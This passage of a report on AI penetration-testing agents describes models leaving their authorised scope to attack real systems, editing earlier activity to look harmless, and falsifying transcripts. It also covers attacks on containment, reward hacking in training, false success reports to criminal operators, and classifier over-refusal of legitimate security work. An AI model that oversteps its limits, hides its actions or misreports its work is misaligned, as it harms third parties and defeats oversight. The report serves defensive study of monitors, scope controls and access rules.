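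Part of that gap may exist because the separate copies had to answer the question directly. But the model in the original run also addressed the question, describing 72 per cent of the results as belonging to the simulation.

Anthropic then replayed the moment just before the model committed to publishing the package. Stronger evidence that the internet was real raised the share of replays in which the model's output stated this from about 11 to 88 per cent, but the model still took the harmful path about 45 per cent of the time, much as before. It stopped publishing the package by the original route only when told unambiguously that the target was live, and in 22 per cent of those replays it still looked for a simulated alternative.

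Anthropic also tested a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope:

| Model turns between the reminder and the action | Replays in which Mythos 5 stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

Mythos 5 could therefore follow a plain instruction about scope, but the instruction's effect faded within a few turns. These replays started from points where the model was already close to a harmful action, so a rule given at the start of a test might work better or worse. The fading effect is another reason to enforce scope in software.

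The evidence in AISI's case is mixed. The model edited earlier activity to look harmless, which suggests it expected people to object. But it may have thought the people were characters in an exercise, and AISI cannot yet say whether or when it understood that they were real.

The research model that stopped by itself may have done so by luck. When Anthropic replayed its run, the model usually continued the attack. In a simulation based on Mythos 5's incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 per cent of the time. Anthropic is unsure how well these rates predict behaviour on real systems.

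### How training may have contributed

Both companies suspect that training rewarded some of this behaviour. OpenAI found that one of its models sometimes received a higher reward for probing its surroundings during training, and so learned to do it more. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing it, but it found a way to copy the original and received full credit.

Anthropic tested this explanation by training a model on 80 exercises it knew models could cheat on. In simulations, the trained model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not misbehave to the same degree. This shows that flawed training can produce such behaviour, but Anthropic could not trace Mythos 5's biased reasoning to any single cause.

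### What carries over to a customer's network

In a commercial penetration test, the agent works within a scope agreed with the customer, so it has less reason to believe that everything it can reach is part of an exercise. It also usually runs on a model that still has its maker's safeguards. However, some of Anthropic's partners use Mythos 5 without its cyber safeguards, and Anthropic is preparing rules for them.

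Anthropic considers this behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out a cyberattack. This offers little reassurance to penetration testing companies, because they do tell the model to carry out an attack. The tests in which people supervised a model showed that staying within scope is also a problem in commercial work.

Some of the laboratories' remedies do not work for tests of customers' networks. Nobody can confirm in advance that a customer's network has a way in, because finding out is the purpose of the test. Breaking into a well-secured network may be impossible, and being given an impossible task seems to have led OpenAI's agents to reach other companies' systems. The agent's instructions should therefore count "no way in found" as a complete result. OpenAI is training its models to stop or ask for help when a task is impossible, but a testing company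 cannot assume that this training will always work.

Full isolation is not possible either. A testing company can block destinations other than the customer's systems, but OpenAI's case shows that any permitted service may offer a way around the block. If the garden shop's agent can download software from a shared service, a flaw in that service could let the agent reach the payment firm. The testing company would need to test the block before each job and limit what the service can connect to.

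The agents also attacked the systems that contained them. A mediator that runs on the same machine as the agent, or uses login details that the agent can read, may fail under such an attack. OpenAI concludes that no single control is reliable enough and recommends several independent ones. For a testing company, this could mean a mediator, a separate network filter and a person who can cut the connection.

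Records need similar protection. METR found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts it examined, so a transcript could show a different command from the one that ran. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. It is unclear whether the two accounts refer to the same records. Either way, METR's finding supports OWASP's requirement for tamper-proof logs.

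Live monitoring is useful in both settings, but some monitors are easier to mislead than others. OpenAI says its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI had improved its monitors using what it learned from that incident, so they might do less well on an unfamiliar attack.

Anthropic's new live monitors, which can block actions, reliably caught the behaviour seen in the company's incidents. Another set of monitors, which review a model's reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 case because they classified everything as simulated based on that reasoning. A monitor for a commercial test should therefore compare the agent's actual connections with the test's scope, regardless of the agent's explanation.

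### The European Commission's response

The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI Act for general-purpose models, has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported the inquiry on 14 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews report, the office found the documents the companies had already disclosed insufficient. It asked about security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor use of their models.

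Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a Bloomberg report that the European Commission could open formal investigations in December or January. The Commission wants to know more about the breaches and whether they affected any organisations based in the EU. A spokesperson confirmed only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies. The AI Office has had enforcement powers since 2 August, and the Commission can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its yearly sales.

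The Act may not apply, because it exempts research activities. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about its scope. Those who doubt it applies point out that both companies' incidents happened during tests. Bloomberg's sources say the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

The models involved make the exemption harder to apply. OpenAI's main model was a prototype it never intended to release, which is consistent with research. But OpenAI also tested a version of GPT-5.6 Sol with reduced safeguards, and customers were already using GPT-5.6. Anthropic also describes some of the models in its incidents as production models. If the exemption covers all such tests, the Act would not apply at the stage when developers deliberately switch safeguards off. But without any exemption, developers might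 test their models' most dangerous abilities less often and so know less about what they release.

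## Misuse, and who is allowed to use the strongest models

A hired tester and an intruder can give a testing agent the same target, and the agent can take the same steps for both. The only difference is that the tester has the owner's permission. If someone claims that the owner of the garden shop has agreed to a test, a model can read the signed agreement but cannot phone the owner or tell whether the signature is real. The company that provides the model can check a customer's identity and look for suspicious patterns across many requests, but it normally has no contact with the target's owner either. Anthropic acknowledges the difficulty, since penetration testers imitate malicious activity on purpose and the difference lies in who is doing the work and under what authorisation.

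### Criminal and state use

Two 2025 Anthropic reports describe attackers who used Claude Code much as a testing company would. The first, from August, describes a criminal who targeted at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services, and threatened to publish their data. The model looked for ways in, collected login details and broke into networks. It also helped choose which data to take and wrote the ransom demands, some for more than $500,000.

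The second report, from November, describes an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations, which succeeded in a small number of cases. Anthropic was highly confident that the Chinese state sponsored the group behind it. It estimated that the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six important points in each attack. They chose the targets, approved the move from gathering information to attacking, and decided what data to take. OWASP's standard asks for human approval at some of the same points in an authorised test.

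The operators had lied about the purpose of the work, and the model could not check. But the model sometimes reported false successes to them, such as login details that did not work or public information presented as a stolen secret.

Both accounts come from Anthropic, whose model the attackers used, and it did not publish the technical data that outsiders would need to verify its estimate of how much of the work the model did. The cases are also more than a year old, and models have improved greatly since. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) predicts that attackers will increasingly use AI at great speed and scale, sometimes without human direction, but it documents no cases of this. Providers can only find misuse on their own services, so their reports would miss an attacker who runs a downloaded model on a private computer.

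### What providers block

Providers train their models to refuse harmful requests, and they also run classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that the company reviews past activity for patterns of misuse. In July 2026, Anthropic published the categories that Fable 5's classifiers use:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
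|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, other malware, denial of service | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, bug bounties, writing exploits | Block until Anthropic can better identify legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Fixing known flaws, installing updates, analysing logs | Allow, apart from false alarms |

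Under these rules, Fable 5 should not test the garden shop, even with the owner's written consent. Anthropic also deliberately blocks part of the low-risk category. It calls this a safety margin, because a classifier that blocked only clearly harmful requests would let some disguised harmful ones through.

A filter with a safety margin can block far more legitimate users than attackers. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 security requests are malicious, and that the filter blocks 99 per cent of those and 5 per cent of the rest. It would block 99 malicious requests and 4,995 legitimate ones, so 98 per cent of the blocked requests would be legitimate. These figures are invented, but the imbalance is hard to avoid when most users are honest.

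Removing the classifiers leaves the model's own training in place. OpenAI measured how often its models complete requests for advanced security work, such as bypassing a login or gaining extra privileges. Its programme for security professionals, Daybreak, has a basic tier called Blue and a more permissive one called Red.

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
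| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Blue access removed the outside filters from GPT-5.6 Sol but barely changed how many of the test's requests it answered, because the model itself still refused. OpenAI had to train a separate model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, to get most of them answered. OpenAI designed the test itself and chose high-risk requests, so the figures do not describe everyday security work. The test also measures only whether a model responds, so GPT-5.6-Cyber's score of 95 per cent does not show that it can tell an authorised request from an unauthorised one.

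### The access programmes in late 2026

OpenAI began offering vetted users more permissive access in February 2026 (OpenAI, *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, 2026). In April, Anthropic gave a small group of organisations its strongest model through Project Glasswing (Anthropic, *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). Both companies now have tiers for different kinds of work. The table is based on Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* and OpenAI's Daybreak terms as of the end of November.

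| Tier | Main uses | Who can apply |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Individuals and organisations |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Authorised penetration tests, exploit development | Organisations, for up to 75 users |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, for up to 25 users |
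| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Code review, malware analysis, incident response | Individuals and organisations |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Advanced authorised assessments, vulnerability research | Organisations |

A penetration testing firm that wants Anthropic's Red Team Access can qualify with a recognised testing accreditation or a recent public credit for discovering a flaw. A smaller firm without either needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers, and a recent report, contract or client reference. Applicants must also attest to security measures such as background checks and controls on outgoing network traffic. Anthropic aims to decide within two weeks but warns that high demand is making reviews take longer.

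An approved testing company needs a second approval to use Claude in work for clients. This approval lets it run Claude as a managed service, in which its own staff operate the model and review everything the client receives. A company with both approvals could test the garden shop and deliver a report, but it could not sell the shop's owner an agent with Red Team Access for the owner to direct, because Anthropic does not yet accept applications for such products.

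OpenAI allows Daybreak users to test systems they do not own if they have explicit authorisation, but forbids them to pass their access on to customers. Companies that want to build the models into services for others must use a separate partner programme. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) reported its launch in June. OpenAI's newest restricted model, GPT-6 Cyber, requires its own approval in addition to Daybreak Red.

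Both companies still refuse some requests from approved users. At every tier, Anthropic bans denial-of-service attacks, extortion and mass destruction of data. It also requires most participants to let it retain their data so it can look for misuse. OpenAI also monitors use and checks identities. Since September it has required individual Daybreak users to protect their accounts with hardware security keys, which makes it harder for a criminal to take over an approved account.

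These checks establish who the tester is, but are weaker evidence that the tester has permission to test a given target. Anthropic asks in-house and government teams to confirm that somebody with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. For outside testing firms, it lists proof of the firm's standing, but not of any particular client's consent. A vetted tester can also leave the scope by accident, as most participants using a model did in the *Beyond Automation* experiment. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes that model as trained to stay within the scope that researchers set. If that training works, it would help prevent accidents, but the model would still rely on its user to state the scope honestly.

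Access terms change quickly. Until 6 October, Anthropic's programme had a single level of access. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI planned to open the model's advanced security abilities to a group of testers and then to Daybreak Blue users. By the end of November, Blue users got fewer refusals from GPT-6 Astra only if their organisation also had Red approval, and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra required Red access.

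### What the restrictions cost testers

While Noumi and colleagues were building Inspectra, the part of the system that writes test prompts for customers' AI products began refusing work it had accepted a week earlier. They had not changed their code, and they attribute the refusals to a change in the provider's classifier.

Noumi and colleagues connect this to the events around Fable 5 in June 2026, and Anthropic's account confirms the sequence of events. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was open only to selected partners. Amazon researchers then found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws that its safeguards should have kept it from reporting. On 12 June the US government barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could not check users' nationalities in real time, so it suspended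 both models for everyone.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days later, and public access to Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. Anthropic says the classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

This supports Noumi and colleagues' general complaint, although they give no dates or counts that would link the refusals they met to this update. They suggest that Anthropic made its filter stricter without making it better at telling good requests from bad ones. The published figures don't show whether that is true, because the 99 per cent applies to one technique and Anthropic has not said how many harmless requests it blocked before and after the change.

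Other testers have run into refusals. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders face high refusal rates from leading models. In the university network test, Claude Code and MAPTA refused the task altogether. When Fable 5 came out, Anthropic's head of product management, Dianne Na Penn, told Fortune (2026) that the company knew it would initially block some harmless requests.

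A model's unexpected refusal can also make a report wrong if the harness records it as a failed attack. Noumi and colleagues recommend running a fixed set of known tasks before each test, so that testers don't mistake a change in the model's behaviour for an improvement in the target's security. They also advise recording which version of the provider's usage policy applied and who authorised the test.

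When Fable 5's classifiers block a request, Anthropic notifies the user and sends the request to the older Opus 4.8, so the model may change partway through a job. The user may miss the notice if the test runs unattended, so the log should record which model produced each answer.

Filters also complicate comparisons between models. Kelly, in a post on the site of the software vendor Waxell, reports that Fable 5.1 scored 55.8 per cent on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, while Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9 per cent. The two are the same model with different safeguards, so the gap is a rough estimate of how much the filters lower the Terminal-Bench score. The Batch's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* points out that a filtered model's score can go out of date because the provider can adjust the filters at any time. A testing company therefore can't assume that it will get the published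 performance, or that results from last month's trial still apply.

### Whether restrictions buy time

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and its maker cannot monitor how people use their copies or withdraw them. Many testing agents, including PentestGPT and CAI, are also open source, so anyone can copy the harness. Some people therefore argue that restrictions hold back only those who obey them. SecurityBrief quotes Mark Lambert of the security company ArmorCode: "Attackers have never waited for permission to use powerful AI". ArmorCode has verified access to Claude and builds products with it, so it benefits from looser rules for approved companies.

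The best evidence for this view comes from the Fable 5 dispute. Anthropic tested other models on the flaws in Amazon's report, and several weaker ones found them too, including Kimi K2.7, from a series of Chinese models with downloadable weights. Fable 5 had also written code demonstrating how to exploit one flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including the small Haiku 4.5. Suspending Fable 5 therefore kept none of these particular results from attackers, while legitimate users lost the model for more than two weeks. Anthropic had an interest in showing that Fable 5's results were not special, but it named the models it compared.

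Open-weight models also have uses that a restricted service cannot easily replace. Some clients do not allow their source code or test results to leave their network. Noumi and colleagues conclude that running an open-weight model on site is the only complete solution for a system with no outside connection.

Supporters of restrictions reply that routine flaws are the wrong test. Without its safeguards, Fable 5 would have the same hacking abilities as Mythos, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*. In early August, OpenAI said it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, and the finished model reached that level. In AISI's comparison, open-weight models were some months behind the leaders in early 2026, before the strongest restricted models pulled further ahead. Restricting a new model can give defenders those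 months to find and fix flaws before attackers do.

Defenders have used such a lead at least once. OpenAI's staff used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two unknown flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs web pages' scripts. They reported them to Google, which fixed a high-severity flaw. Nobody knows whether attackers would have found it in the meantime, so the example shows that a head start can be useful but not how many attacks it prevents.

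The two sides are partly talking about different abilities. Blocking a commercial model from finding a flaw mostly inconveniences defenders if a free model can already find it, but if only the newest models can, a block may protect people until open-weight models catch up. Anthropic's draft scale for rating ways around its safeguards applies this principle. Its example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A technique that made a model reveal Log4Shell before anyone else knew of it would have been serious, but it would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

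Restricting open-source harnesses is harder to justify on this basis. General coding agents already match many specialised ones, so an attacker with a strong model may gain little from a published design. Incalmo is a counterexample, because its ready-made actions made small models much more capable. But small testing firms and researchers also use published designs, and have fewer resources to build their own.

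### More flaws than fixes

A head start for defenders protects people only if someone repairs the flaws. In August, OpenAI said GPT-5.6-Cyber had found more than 400 privilege-escalation flaws in the core of one popular operating system and three critical flaws in a popular database. The company was still working with maintainers and partners to disclose and repair them.

Someone has to read every report, even those that turn out to be duplicates or harmless bugs. If maintainers received 5,000 reports and each took four hours to assess, which is at the low end of Stenberg's estimate, they would need 20,000 hours, or roughly ten years of full-time work for one person. Many projects would share that work, but volunteers run some of them.

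Finding vulnerabilities faster can make a project's backlog of unfixed ones much worse. If a project receives 100 valid reports a week and fixes 60, it has 400 waiting after ten weeks. If better models double the reports and the project still fixes 60, it has 1,400. Each open report describes a weakness that an attacker might find independently. Publishing a fix is also risky, because attackers can study it to learn how to attack anyone who has not installed it. Anthropic gives this risk as a reason for blocking automatic exploit generation.

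Anthropic has announced a $35 million fund for the security of open-source software. OpenAI has committed $1 billion through *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* to subsidised access, training and technical support for organisations that provide essential services. OpenAI's tools can also prepare fixes for a person to review, which should reduce the work on each flaw. But subsidised access to a model that finds more flaws could lengthen the backlog of unfixed flaws unless maintainers also get help reviewing and releasing the fixes.

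The garden shop could have the same problem on a smaller scale. If an agent reports forty weaknesses and the shop has one part-time programmer, a clear order for fixing them helps the owner more than ten further findings. The programmer should fix the invoice page first, because it exposes customers' addresses.

### Who is responsible when a test goes too far

OpenAI's August 2026 terms for its trusted-access programme make customers responsible for everything that happens under their approved accounts. If use of those accounts breaks the programme's rules and a third party makes a claim, the customer must cover OpenAI's costs. The usual limits on the customer's liability do not apply, although some government bodies are exempt. A testing firm whose agent attacked the payment company could therefore face a very large bill, even if the model chose the target.

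Such a contract only divides costs between the provider and its customer. It does not determine whether the payment company could also sue OpenAI, or whether anyone committed a crime. The shop owner's signature may not protect the tester either. Noumi and colleagues warn that scanning systems a client does not wholly own can count as unauthorised access even when the client ordered the test. It is unclear how the law would treat a tester whose agent ignored a correctly written scope, and the answer may differ between countries.
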